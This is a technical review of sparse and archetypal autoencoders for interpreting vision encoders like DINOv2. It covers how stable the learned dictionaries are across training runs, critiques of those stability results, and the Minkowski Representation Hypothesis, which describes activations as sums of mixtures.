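An ordinary autoencoder's atoms can point in any direction, including directions far from every patch's activation. Fel and colleagues suspected that this freedom caused the instability. They therefore required every atom to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This constraint comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method that Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced in 1994.

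Averaging over hundreds of millions of patches would be impractical, so the researchers first ran k-means clustering, which sorts the activations into groups of similar ones and replaces each group with its average, or centroid. This gave 32,000 centroids. If the rows of $C$ are the centroids and each row of $W$ holds the weights for one atom, the dictionary is

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

In the strict version, $\Lambda$ is zero, the centroids stay fixed, and training changes only the decoder's weights $W$. The relaxed version adds a small correction, of length at most $\delta$, to each atom. Without it, some patches are hard to reconstruct, because the centroids are averages that lie inside the cloud of activations and miss its extremes.

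In the example of striped surfaces, a zebra patch had the activation $s + a$, where $s$ is the direction for stripes and $a$ the one for zebras. If $b$ and $c$ are the directions for shirts and awnings, the average of the three kinds of striped patch is $s + (a + b + c)/3$. Its cosine with $s$ is 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a zebra patch alone. Averaging weakens what distinguishes the patches relative to what they share, so an archetypal atom can come close to "stripes in general" while still being an average of real activations. A suitable correction could remove the remaining $(a + b + c)/3$.

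Fel and colleagues also give a bound on how far apart two archetypal dictionaries can be, but it is little evidence that repeated runs agree. When both runs use the same data matrix $A$, the bound is $2\sqrt{k}\,\lVert A \rVert$ for $k$ atoms. The triangle inequality gives the same limit for any two dictionaries of weighted averages, however different their atoms. The evidence for stability is therefore the measured score of 0.93.

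### Class directions, collages and petal edges

Two runs could agree perfectly on atoms that correspond to nothing in particular. Fel and colleagues therefore also compared the dictionaries with known targets.

One set of targets was the weight vectors that a classifier uses to score each class. For each class, the researchers found the atom with the highest dot product with that vector, then averaged these dot products over the classes. With 32,000 latents on a supervised ViT, the TopK dictionary scored 0.29 and the best relaxed archetypal one 0.50. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the scores were 0.17 and 0.56. But with only 512 latents on ConvNeXt, the relaxed archetypal version with the loosest limit $\delta$ scored 0.12, below TopK's 0.17.

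This is a useful check that the dictionary contains directions the classifier uses. But like label entropy, it is a poor check on colour and texture latents, which should contribute a little to many classes. An average of similar patches, by contrast, will often resemble a typical member of a class.

For the second benchmark, Fel and colleagues generated pictures of objects in twelve categories, including gems, birds and playing cards, and made collages of four different objects from the same category. Each category had between 9 and 20 objects, and the dictionary had exactly one latent per object. For every object, they found the latent and threshold that best predicted whether it was in the image. On DINOv2, average accuracy was 80% for the L1 autoencoder, 81% for TopK, 94% for the relaxed archetypal version and 95% for the strict one.

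The gap is more impressive than it looks. If a category has 20 objects and each collage shows four, any given object is missing from 80% of the collages, so a latent that never activates would be right 80% of the time. With nine objects, it would be right 56% of the time. The ordinary autoencoders may have isolated few of the objects, while the archetypal ones clearly found most of them. However, the objects differ in colour, texture and outline at once, so a latent that responded only to a gem's colour would still count as having found the gem. The number of objects in real photographs is also unknown, so the dictionary size can't be matched to it.

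Fel and colleagues then examined a relaxed archetypal dictionary of 16,000 latents for DINOv2. One latent is active on the shadows of dogs, another on barbers but not their customers, and a third along the edges of flower petals. The five most important latents for rabbits include separate ones for the ears, face, body and paws. The TopK dictionary divided the animal less clearly. Other latents form clusters, such as one for hand positions and one for the undersides of things such as birds and aeroplanes.

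The petal-edge latent is a narrow shape feature, since it describes a contour on only one kind of object. Nobody has reported whether it responds equally to pointed and rounded petals. The shadow latent is consistent with the later finding that DINOv3 represents a cast shadow separately from the object that casts it. Fel and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 may use shadows to judge depth, but they did not test this by switching the latent off. These latents were all hand-picked as examples.

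### When both runs start from the same dictionary

In *Ablating Archetypes* (June 2026), Brzozowski and Chung pointed out a problem with the stability result. The public code sets $W$ to the identity matrix before training, so every atom begins as one of the centroids. All runs share centroids from a single k-means calculation, so two archetypal runs start with exactly the same dictionary, whereas two ordinary runs start with different random ones. An ordinary autoencoder trained twice with the same seed can get a perfect stability score, but that score would not measure anything about the encoder.

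Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end of training, from stabilisation, where they start out different and become more similar. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the dictionary.

To separate the two explanations, they reran the archetypal method's example code on DINOv2 patches and added an ordinary TopK autoencoder that starts from the centroids. The table shows the distance between runs (1 minus the stability score).

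| | Different random starts | Shared start from the centroids |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK autoencoder | 0.433 | 0.068 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | not reported | 0.243 |

Ordinary TopK dictionaries are unstable when trained from random starts, with a stability of 0.57, close to the 0.54 that Fel and colleagues found. A shared start raises stability to 0.93 without any archetypal constraint. With the constraint, stability reaches only 0.76, and reconstruction is slightly worse, at 54% of the variance against 57%. A shared start alone therefore produces agreement as close as the published result for archetypal autoencoders.

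The table lacks the entry that would show whether the constraint itself makes runs agree. Brzozowski and Chung tested this combination only on the language model Pythia-160m. They gave each archetypal run its own random weights $W$ and tracked the average distance from each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other run. This distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while the distance between ordinary TopK runs fell to about 0.17. The constraint slowed convergence in that model, but whether it does the same for patches of photographs is unknown.

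A second objection is that a large offset shared by all activations raises the cosine between them, even if they otherwise differ. If two atoms have perpendicular distinctive parts of length 1, adding the same offset of length 0.65 to both raises their cosine from 0 to 0.30. Brzozowski and Chung measured a similar average cosine between DINOv2 centroids, 0.298, which fell to about zero after they subtracted the mean activation. An archetypal atom inherits the offset because it is an average of centroids. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the data, which would remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or library. Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean in their own experiments, so the distances in the table don't have this problem.

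The critique's vision experiment tried only one group of settings and used only patches from pictures of rabbits, whereas Fel and colleagues used all of ImageNet. The constraint might help with other sparsity levels or longer training. Fel and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. A convincing reply would repeat the k-means step with different seeds and different images for each run, randomise $W$, and show that the archetypal dictionaries still end up closer together than the ordinary ones.

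Some of the case for archetypal autoencoders still holds. The class directions and the collages have known targets, so those scores don't depend on two runs agreeing, and the atoms stay close to real activations. Brzozowski and Chung explicitly make no claim about the method's other benefits. But the centroids could also explain part of the benchmark results, and nobody has reported how an ordinary TopK autoencoder initialized from the same centroids performs on those benchmarks. The question also affects later work, because Fel's group used an archetypal autoencoder for its dictionary of 32,000 DINOv2 concepts.

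### Changing the code and the encoder

Two runs can learn identical dictionaries and still encode the same patch with different atoms. Suppose that both dictionaries have atoms for red and yellow at right angles, and two more for a reddish and a yellowish orange, $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(0.45, 0.89)$. An autoencoder with two active latents can reconstruct the orange activation $(0.71, 0.71)$ exactly from 0.71 each of red and yellow, or from 0.53 each of the two oranges. If the first run uses red and yellow and the second uses the two oranges, a map of "red" patches would include this patch only in the first run, even though the stability score is 1. An L1 penalty would favour the two oranges because their coefficients have a smaller sum, but TopK limits only the number of active latents, which is two for both encodings.

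In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved that this can happen in general and tried to prevent it with three changes to a TopK autoencoder. The first lets latents take negative values, so one atom can represent two opposite directions. The second penalises sets of atoms that overlap too much when they are active together. The third replaces the single-step encoder with one that refines its code five times. They tested the changes on DINOv2 patches and a language model, with 4,096 latents, 40 active at a time, and a different random start for each run.

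| Autoencoder on DINOv2 | Average matched cosine | Overlap of active latents | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.217 |
| with negative values | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.235 |
| with the overlap penalty as well | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.237 |
| with the five-step encoder as well | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.191 |

The overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. An overlap of 0.519 means that about 27 of the 40 latents active on a typical patch have an active partner in the other run. The penalty raises this only slightly, to about 30, and the five-step encoder lowers it to about 21 even though it reconstructs best. The same encoder made runs agree almost perfectly on artificial data, so real activations evidently present difficulties that artificial ones lack. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the problem is in the optimisation.

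According to their proof, two training runs must nearly agree if the reconstruction error is small enough and the active atoms overlap little. After the paper was accepted, they checked it with the proof software Lean, found that one assumption was too weak, and replaced it with a stronger one about how varied the codes have to be. The error on DINOv2 is about 0.2, so the guarantee is of limited practical use.

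The first score in the table, 0.836 for an unmodified TopK autoencoder on DINOv2, compares with 0.54 in the archetypal study. That difference is larger than any of the redesigns made. Nelson and colleagues used a training recipe that initialises the encoder to match the decoder and revives dead latents, and they allowed 40 active latents instead of roughly 200. Either the recipe or the number of active latents could have contributed to the difference, so a stability score for TopK on DINOv2 means little without details of how the autoencoder was trained.

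*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) removed the encoder. Its method, ConSDL, searches for the best L1 code for each activation separately. It then re-estimates the strengths of the chosen latents without the L1 penalty, which undoes the shrinkage the penalty causes, and adjusts the atoms last. It also penalises very similar atoms that are active on the same input. Neighbouring hue atoms would often be both similar and active together, so this penalty could discourage a fine division of the colour circle.

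Choi and colleagues tested each method on artificial 768-dimensional data whose true directions were known. When all directions were equally common, the average cosine between TopK's atoms and the true directions fell from 0.98 with 3,072 directions to 0.81 with 6,144 and 0.23 with 9,216. ConSDL recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Across methods, dictionaries that agreed better between runs were closer to the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90. This supports using stability as a sign of correctness where the encoder has a finite list of directions, but not for an attribute such as hue, which has no correct list of atoms to recover.

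On real activations from two vision and two language models, ConSDL's dictionaries agreed 17.6% more between runs than the average of six other autoencoders, which did not include the archetypal version.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) proposes another remedy. In an ordinary autoencoder, a latent's encoder direction can be almost perpendicular to its atom. The new method forces the dot product of the two to be exactly 1, so an activation equal to the atom produces a response of 1 before any offset. With this constraint, runs agreed better, and dead latents, about 20% of an ordinary L1 dictionary of 4,096, almost disappeared. The experiments covered only the language models Pythia and Gemma 2, so the benefit for image encoders is unconfirmed.

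### One plane, two sets of colours

An atom that does not reappear in other training runs may still belong to a subspace that does. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied this in the language model GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer, identical except for the random start, and counted how often each atom had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in the other runs. About 52% of the atoms reappeared almost every time and about 10% almost never, with relatively few in between. At least in GPT-2, it is more accurate to say that some atoms reappear and others vanish than that every atom shifts by the same amount.

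The atoms that didn't reappear occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the dimensions they occupied in one run accounted well for the unstable atoms of another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features had separate directions and 20 shared a single plane. Autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run. They also found the plane, but each of the 20 features in it had only about a one-in-four chance of reappearing.

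This could happen with hue in an image encoder. Suppose red, yellow, green and blue lie a quarter turn apart on the hue circle, and each of two dictionaries covers the circle with four evenly spaced atoms. The first run puts them at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and someone names the latents red, yellow, green and blue. The second run's atoms are offset by 45°, so they are named orange, lime, turquoise and purple, and the two runs have no colour name in common. Each matched pair of atoms has a cosine of only 0.71, yet both sets span the same plane and reconstruct every hue equally well.

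The worst offset for four atoms is 45°. The table gives the matched cosine for the worst offset and the average over random offsets.

| Atoms on the circle | Worst offset | Cosine at the worst offset | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 11.25° | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Evenly spaced atoms on one circle can't explain a score as low as 0.54 unless there are fewer than four of them. Attributes that vary in more ways, such as texture, leave more room for disagreement. The table also shows that runs can score highly even when the boundaries between atoms are arbitrary. With sixteen atoms, two runs match almost perfectly wherever each places its atoms on the circle, because every atom in one run has a close neighbour in the other. Stability would then be good evidence that the encoder represents hue, but no evidence that it divides hue into sixteen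 colours.

No published study has checked whether the unstable colour or curve latents of an image encoder share a plane in this way. Someone could train ten autoencoders on the same layer, show each one patches that run through the hues in small steps, and record the hue at which each latent responds most strongly. Peaks at the same hues in all ten runs would suggest that the image encoder favours those colours. If the peaks differed between runs while the plane stayed the same, the division into colours would come from the autoencoder.

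In GPT-2 dictionaries of similar sparsity, 0.3% of L1 atoms almost never reappeared in other training runs, compared with 9.8% for TopK. However, the L1 dictionary recovered only 83% of the variance, while the TopK one recovered 89%. Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off between stability and reconstruction on DINOv2. Allowing more active latents made TopK less stable, which may help explain the low score in the archetypal study. The ranking is not settled, because Brzozowski and Chung note that another language-model study found TopK more consistent than L1.

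Unstable atoms seem to matter less than stable ones. Removing them from the GPT-2 dictionary did far less damage to the reconstruction than removing a quarter as many stable atoms. The unstable atoms were also active less often, and mostly on word fragments and punctuation. Their visual equivalent is unclear, but it could be rare mixtures of colour and object, or fine shades that few photographs contain.

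### Removing a latent and its match

Someone who edits an encoder needs to know whether removing a "blue feathers" latent has the same effect whichever training run it comes from. Li tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each sampled latent, Li removed its contribution, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the output, then did the same with its match from another run. A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change.

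| Setting | Pairs that passed | Latents that passed in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 latents | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 latents | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents | 70% | 368 of 640 |

When Li paired latents with the wrong partners from the same dictionaries, none of the pairs passed, so these shares are well above chance. But the layer 6 dictionary had 552 active latents on a typical token, while the smaller layer 11 dictionary had 76, so the shares don't show that middle layers are inherently less reproducible.

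Similar atoms were necessary but not sufficient. No pair without a strong match passed in these three settings, yet at layer 6, 208 of the 512 strong matches failed. Two latents can add the same direction on different patches. Li's measure of how far their contributions differ before the later layers run takes this into account:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the atoms, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across all patches, and $r$ is the ratio of the overall sizes of those activations. With the 25% limit, this measure predicted the outcome correctly for about 99% of pairs. One exception, a pair that differed by only 18% at the edited layer but by 45% at the output, persisted on new images.

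The hue circle fails this test even though both runs find the same plane. If all hues are equally common and each latent's activation falls off as the cosine of the angle, the matched latents for red and orange have $c = 0.71$, $\rho = 0.76$ and $r = 1$, which gives an error of 0.93. The best weighted sum of all four latents from the second run still fails, with an error of 0.43, because they switch on and off at different hues from the "red" latent. Li found a similar result in real dictionaries, where a weighted sum of every latent in the other run raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345 at layer 6, and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the smaller layer 11 dictionary.

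Removing all four hue latents together would have the same effect in both runs, since each set adds up to the same activation. An edit to hue as a whole can therefore carry over from one dictionary to another even when an edit to "red" does not. Li's experiments only removed latents one at a time. Li also tried to check whether latents that passed kept the same name in other runs, but the image collection's labels cover objects, and too few latents matched a label to tell.

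## A dictionary of 32,000 concepts for DINOv2

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an archetypal autoencoder to catalogue the concepts DINOv2 represents and to find out which ones different tasks rely on. The results made them doubt that a list of separate directions best describes the encoder, so they proposed a description based on mixtures.

The dictionary has 32,000 atoms for the 768-dimensional activations of a ViT-Base version of DINOv2. This model turns each image into 261 tokens: 256 patches in a 16 × 16 grid, a class token and four register tokens. The dictionary uses an average of eight atoms per token, far fewer than PatchSAE uses, and recovers more than 88% of the variance. As in the earlier archetypal study, every atom is a weighted average of real activations, represented here by 128,000 centroids from 1.4 million ImageNet pictures. Some atoms probably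 combine several attributes, because eight is a small number for describing a patch's colour, texture, contour and place in an object.

### How much a task relies on a latent

People usually apply DINOv2 to a task by training a linear readout on its activations and leaving the encoder unchanged. Fel and colleagues examined readouts for three tasks: classifying ImageNet pictures, assigning each patch of an ADE20K picture to a category (segmentation), and estimating each patch's distance from the camera by choosing among 256 ranges.

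A latent's importance to an output is the amount it adds to that output's score, averaged over all tokens. With $c$ for the output's weight vector, $w_j$ for the latent's atom and $\bar{z}_j$ for its average activation, this is:

$$\phi_j(c) = \bar{z}_j\,(c \cdot w_j)$$

Suppose a "rabbit" latent has a strength of 4 on 40 of a picture's 256 patches, and its atom has a dot product of 0.3 with the weights for the class "rabbit". Its average activation is 0.63 and its importance is 0.19. A second latent has a strength of 1.5 on 200 patches and a dot product of 0.2. Its average activation is 1.17 and its importance is 0.23, so it ranks higher. This ranking suits a classifier that averages over patches, as DINOv2's does in part. But a latent for an uncommon texture can rank low even if it determines the predicted class in the few pictures where it is active.

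Classification uses more of the dictionary than segmentation or depth estimation. Fel and colleagues suggest that this is because its readout has more independent outputs. For each task, the atoms of the 100 most important latents are more similar to each other than those of random latents. They interpret this as a sign that each task has its own region of activation space. But choosing latents by importance could produce some of this similarity by itself, and the comparison with random latents doesn't control for that. For example, two atoms that each have a cosine of 0.5 with the same weight vector, and nothing else in common, have a cosine of 0.25 with each other.

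### What the three tasks use

The table lists the main kinds of latent that Fel and colleagues found among the most important ones.

| Task | What the latents respond to | Examples | Type of feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | an object or its parts | a rabbit | several attributes at once |
| Classification | everything except the object | the surroundings of a rabbit, fox or cat | a relation to the object |
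| Segmentation | boundaries of objects | animal ears, tower edges, sea urchin spines | shape |
| Depth | perspective | converging lines | shape |
| Depth | light and shadow | soft gradients, cast shadows | shading |
| Depth | changes in fine detail | a sharp area next to a blurred one | texture |

The second and most surprising kind is what Fel and colleagues call "elsewhere" concepts. For several ImageNet classes, one of the three most important latents is active on most of the picture but not on the animal itself. It switches off when the animal is removed, so it is not an ordinary background detector. To test this, the researchers ran the encoder on 8,000 randomly masked copies of a picture and found that the latent's activation depended most on whether the animal was visible. They describe the latent as a kind of negation, meaning roughly "there is a rabbit, but not here". They also mention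 a simpler explanation, that the encoder spreads evidence for the animal over the whole picture.

Either way, these latents make it risky to name texture latents from their masks. If a mask highlights the grass around a rabbit, the latent can be mistaken for a grass latent. CLIP's "Despair" latent, which was active on a bare floor, had the same problem.

The 50 most important latents for segmentation all follow the contours of objects. They are shape features in a limited sense, because they mark where an object ends. Nobody has reported whether they also distinguish a straight edge from a curved one, or a left-facing edge from a right-facing one. When the researchers projected the 500 most important segmentation atoms onto two dimensions, the atoms formed an arc. Atoms that each cover part of a continuous attribute could form such an arc, but the researchers didn't identify anything that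 changes along it.

Fifty latents out of 32,000 are too few to establish the claim in the conference version's abstract that segmentation relies exclusively on boundary detectors. The "sand" latent in the Ohio State experiment on DINOv2 is evidence against it, since at least one segmentation readout used that latent for a surface.

The evidence for the depth features is better because Fel and colleagues altered the images in five ways and measured how each change affected the 100 most important depth latents. Perspective latents reacted to geometric warping and to a filter that keeps only fine detail. Shadow latents reacted mainly to a median filter, which smooths away soft shading. The third group reacted to both the median filter and a general blur. In their summary, they call this group "texture-gradient" cues because it responds to a change in texture from one area to another, not to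 a particular texture such as stripes or fur.

These groups overlap, as many latents reacted to several manipulations and the median filter affected two groups. None of the manipulations changed only the colours, so the tests couldn't show whether any depth latent depends on hue. Colour is also missing from the leading kinds of latent for the other two tasks. It may still contribute through latents that combine it with an object, as in PatchSAE's "yellow flowers", or through individually less important latents.

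### Illumination and blur on the register tokens

The encoder can use the four register tokens, which belong to no patch, to store information about the whole image. To see which latents are specific to certain tokens, Fel and colleagues averaged each latent's activation at each of the 261 token positions and calculated the entropy of those averages across positions. This is similar to label entropy, but with token positions in place of classes. A latent active equally on the four registers and nowhere else has an entropy of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, while one active equally at all positions has an entropy of $\ln 261 \approx 5.56$.

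Only one latent was active exclusively on the class token. It was active in every image, so it probably just identifies the token. Hundreds of latents were active only on registers. The images that activate each of these most strongly share a property such as lighting style, motion blur, rippling light cast by water, artistic style or wide-angle lens distortion. Fry's class-token dictionary for CLIP had similar latents for pixelation and coloured fringes.

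Illumination and blur vary continuously, but the evidence for these latents comes from selected examples. The study doesn't show whether one latent gets stronger as a picture gets blurrier or whether different latents respond to slight and heavy blur. Later lighting tests on DINOv3, which moved a simulated sun, give better evidence of how latents respond to gradual changes. A mask doesn't help with a register latent either, because a register token has no location in the picture.

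### Opposed atoms and the search for colour pairs

Latents in this dictionary can't be negative, so an attribute with two opposite ends needs two latents. Fel and colleagues found a few pairs of atoms that point in almost exactly opposite directions. The three pairs they illustrate contrast vertical with horizontal lines, white with black shirts, and a person on the left with a person on the right.

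Of the three illustrated pairs, only the white and black shirts are a colour pair. These two latents differ in lightness rather than hue, and both are tied to shirts. None of the pairs opposes red to green or blue to yellow, although image-compression networks had two opponent axes for hue. Three pairs are too few to conclude that DINOv2 has no such axes. The dictionary is available online, so someone could look for the atom most nearly opposite to each colour latent.

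The opposed atoms for horizontal and vertical lines may be two points on a circle. A line looks the same after half a turn, so an encoder that represents its angle $\theta$ continuously could use the point $(\cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta)$. This puts horizontal lines (0°) at $(1, 0)$, vertical lines (90°) at $(-1, 0)$, and the two diagonals at $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. If DINOv2 represents lines this way, the dictionary should also contain an opposed pair for the diagonals, perpendicular to the first pair. Without checking for that second pair, we can't tell whether the first is two points on a circle or the ends of a single axis.

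### Departures from a list of perpendicular directions

Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that an encoder stores many rarely active features along nearly perpendicular directions, which researchers call the Linear Representation Hypothesis. Fel and colleagues searched numerically for the arrangement of 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions that comes closest to perpendicular. In the best one they found, every pair of directions was within four degrees of a right angle (an absolute cosine of at most 0.066).

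The learned atoms are less evenly spread than either this or random directions. Most pairs are close to perpendicular, but some atoms form tight clusters, and the dictionary as a whole is concentrated in fewer dimensions than the activation vector has. Atoms with similar directions are only slightly more likely to be active on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.28. We would expect a low correlation if the atoms in some clusters represent different values of the same attribute. For example, latents for yellow and orange would have similar atoms but would often be active on different tokens.

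Position in the image is the clearest case of a continuous attribute. Fel and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify each token's exact position at every layer, and these were almost perfect up to layer 8 but much worse afterwards. The space spanned by the position directions also shrank, from many dimensions in the early layers to about two at the end. The encoder seems to start with something like a separate direction for each place and finish with horizontal and vertical coordinates. The dictionary represents this plane with three latents, for left, right and bottom, which are weakly active across the whole dataset. These are three of the four ends of the two axes, which is close to the solution that Michaud and colleagues found for points at varying distances from the centre of a circle.

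The researchers then looked at the tokens of single images without the dictionary. Neighbouring patches formed smooth, connected sets in a few dimensions, and the changes between patches often followed object boundaries. This smoothness remained after the researchers removed the directions that encode position. They concluded that patches may lie between a small number of landmark points.

### Tokens as sums of mixtures

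Fel and colleagues developed this idea into the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. It has four parts, the last of which appears only in the definition in the conference version:

1. Certain points in activation space serve as landmarks, or archetypes. They form groups, such as one for animals, one for colours and one for textures.
2. Each active group contributes a weighted average of its landmarks. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the contribution always lies between the landmarks.
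3. A token is the sum of the contributions from a few groups.
4. Landmarks in the same group tend to be active on the same tokens.

A patch of brown rabbit fur would therefore be close to "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures, and its activation would be the sum of the three contributions. In symbols, with $S$ the set of active groups and $a_j$ the landmarks in group $T_i$,

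$$x = \sum_{i \in S}\ \sum_{j \in T_i} z_j\, a_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j \in T_i} z_j = 1$$

Each group's averages fill a flat-sided region with the landmarks at its corners. Adding one point from each region in every possible way gives a larger region, called the Minkowski sum. The idea also draws on the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, who described concepts as regions in which anything between two members is also a member.

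For a small example with colour, suppose activations have length 3 and there are two groups. The colour landmarks are red at $(4, 0, 0)$, yellow at $(0, 4, 0)$ and grey at $(0, 0, 0)$. The texture landmarks are fluffy at $(0, 0, 2)$ and smooth at $(0, 0, -2)$. A patch of a ginger cat is half red and half yellow, and three quarters fluffy and one quarter smooth:

$$\underbrace{0.5\,(4,0,0) + 0.5\,(0,4,0)}_{\text{colour: }(2,\,2,\,0)} + \underbrace{0.75\,(0,0,2) + 0.25\,(0,0,-2)}_{\text{texture: }(0,\,0,\,1)} = (2,\ 2,\ 1)$$

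For a paler orange, the colour weights could be a quarter red, a quarter yellow and half grey, which gives $(1, 1, 0)$. The group can therefore represent hue and saturation without a separate landmark for every shade.

The hypothesis also predicts a limit to editing. With an ordinary autoencoder, raising a "red" latent by 5 units can move the patch to $(7, 2, 1)$, which no mixture of these landmarks can produce. In the mixture model, the patch is reddest at $(4, 0, 1)$, where the red landmark has all the colour weight. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why increasing a latent beyond a certain strength often stops helping or starts to do harm.

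Mixtures work less well for a full circle of hues. The orange halfway between red and yellow is only 2.83 units from grey, whereas the two landmarks are 4 units away. An orange as vivid as the landmarks would be at $(2.83, 2.83, 0)$, outside the region, so it needs its own landmark. With four landmarks evenly spaced around the circle, the region falls short of the most vivid hues by up to 29%, compared with 7.6% for eight landmarks and 1.9% for sixteen. More landmarks always help, so the hypothesis, like an ordinary dictionary, does not determine how many colours there are.

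### What attention proves

The theoretical argument for the hypothesis comes from how attention works. An attention step has several heads that run in parallel. For each token, every head computes a weighted average of vectors derived from all the tokens, with positive weights that add up to 1. The step then applies a linear map to each head's average and adds the results. Its output is therefore a sum of mixtures, as Fel and colleagues prove formally.

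The proof does not establish the full hypothesis. The hypothesis requires a fixed set of landmarks, but the vectors that a head averages are computed from the current image and change from image to image. Every head contributes to every token, whereas under the hypothesis only a few groups do. A token's activation also includes what it carries over from earlier layers and the output of each layer's small network, and neither has to be a mixture.

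DINOv2's training is another reason to consider the idea, because the student and teacher compare each token with 128,000 learned prototypes and turn the results into weights that add up to 1. But this happens in an extra network on top of the encoder, so the encoder's activations need not be mixtures of prototypes.

### Three tests on ImageNet patches

Fel and colleagues offer three observations from DINOv2's last layer.

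In the first test, a straight line from one token to another soon left the area where real activations lie, while a path that hopped between neighbouring tokens stayed close to them. They count this in favour of the hypothesis, but a sum of convex regions is also convex, so a straight line between two of its points stays inside. In the example, the point halfway between $(2, 2, 1)$ and $(4, 0, -1)$ is $(3, 1, 0)$, which is a valid mixture. Straight lines could leave the region if the two tokens use different groups, which the hypothesis allows. But a path of short hops between real tokens stays close to the data whatever shape the data have.

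The second test used archetypal analysis, which reconstructs every token as an average of a few landmarks from a single group. With about ten landmarks per image, it matched or beat a sparse autoencoder. The comparison favours archetypal analysis, because it can choose new landmarks for each image while the autoencoder has one dictionary for all images. Ten landmarks also span at most nine dimensions, so principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, would reconstruct the tokens at least as well with nine components around their mean. The result is good evidence that the patches of one image occupy few dimensions, but it doesn't show that they are mixtures of landmarks.

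In the third test, the landmarks fell into groups that tended to be active together, as the fourth part of the hypothesis predicts. The sparse autoencoder's 32,000 latents showed no such clear groups. However, the researchers sorted the landmarks by cluster before plotting them, which makes groups easier to see, and the plot has no shuffled version for comparison.

Fel and colleagues call this a working hypothesis and note that the evidence is preliminary, observational and from a single model. They don't claim to have refuted the Linear Representation Hypothesis or to have identified the groups. They also prove that the groups generally can't be identified uniquely from a single layer's activations. In the example, texture contributes between −2 and 2 to the third coordinate. Two separate groups that contribute between −1.5 and 1.5 and between −0.5 and 0.5 would produce exactly the same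 activations. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend using attention weights and earlier layers to find the groups.

Their later work keeps the idea of regions but drops the requirement that weights add up to 1. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, for example, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe a DINOv3 block for arches. Its activation changes smoothly from the foot of an arch to the top, whether the arch belongs to a viaduct or a church.

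### Atoms made from averages

The archetypal constraint could be the reason some of the directions are not perpendicular. In the earlier example of striped surfaces, the directions for stripes, zebras and shirts are all perpendicular, but a patch of zebra stripes and a patch of striped shirt have a cosine of 0.5 because they share the stripes direction. A dictionary whose atoms must stay close to real patches will therefore contain clusters of similar atoms even if the encoder's features are perpendicular.

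Comparisons with random directions and the best numerical arrangement are not enough to rule this out. The missing comparison is with an ordinary autoencoder of the same size trained on the same activations. If its atoms formed the same clusters, the constraint would not be the explanation. The objection doesn't apply to the smooth sets of patches or the two-dimensional plane for position, because Fel and colleagues found those without the dictionary. The argument also isn't circular, because the constraint makes each atom an average of tokens, while the hypothesis is that each token is a sum of averages.

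Fel and colleagues chose the archetypal method because they considered it stable across training runs, but Brzozowski and Chung attribute most of that stability to a shared starting dictionary. Their criticism may not apply here in the same form. This dictionary has four times as many centroids as atoms, so it can't simply start with one atom per centroid, and Fel and colleagues describe its starting point as random. But they report no second training run, so nobody knows how many of the 32,000 latents another run would find again.

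The broader findings may be more likely than the individual latents to recur in a new dictionary. If DINOv2 behaves like the language models in which Gerasimov and colleagues found reproducible subspaces, a new dictionary should again have boundary latents for segmentation and shadow latents for depth, though it might divide them differently. The number of register latents and the list of opposed pairs are less certain to recur. One way to test this would be to train a second dictionary with new centroids and a new random start, then repeat the importance calculation for the same three readouts.
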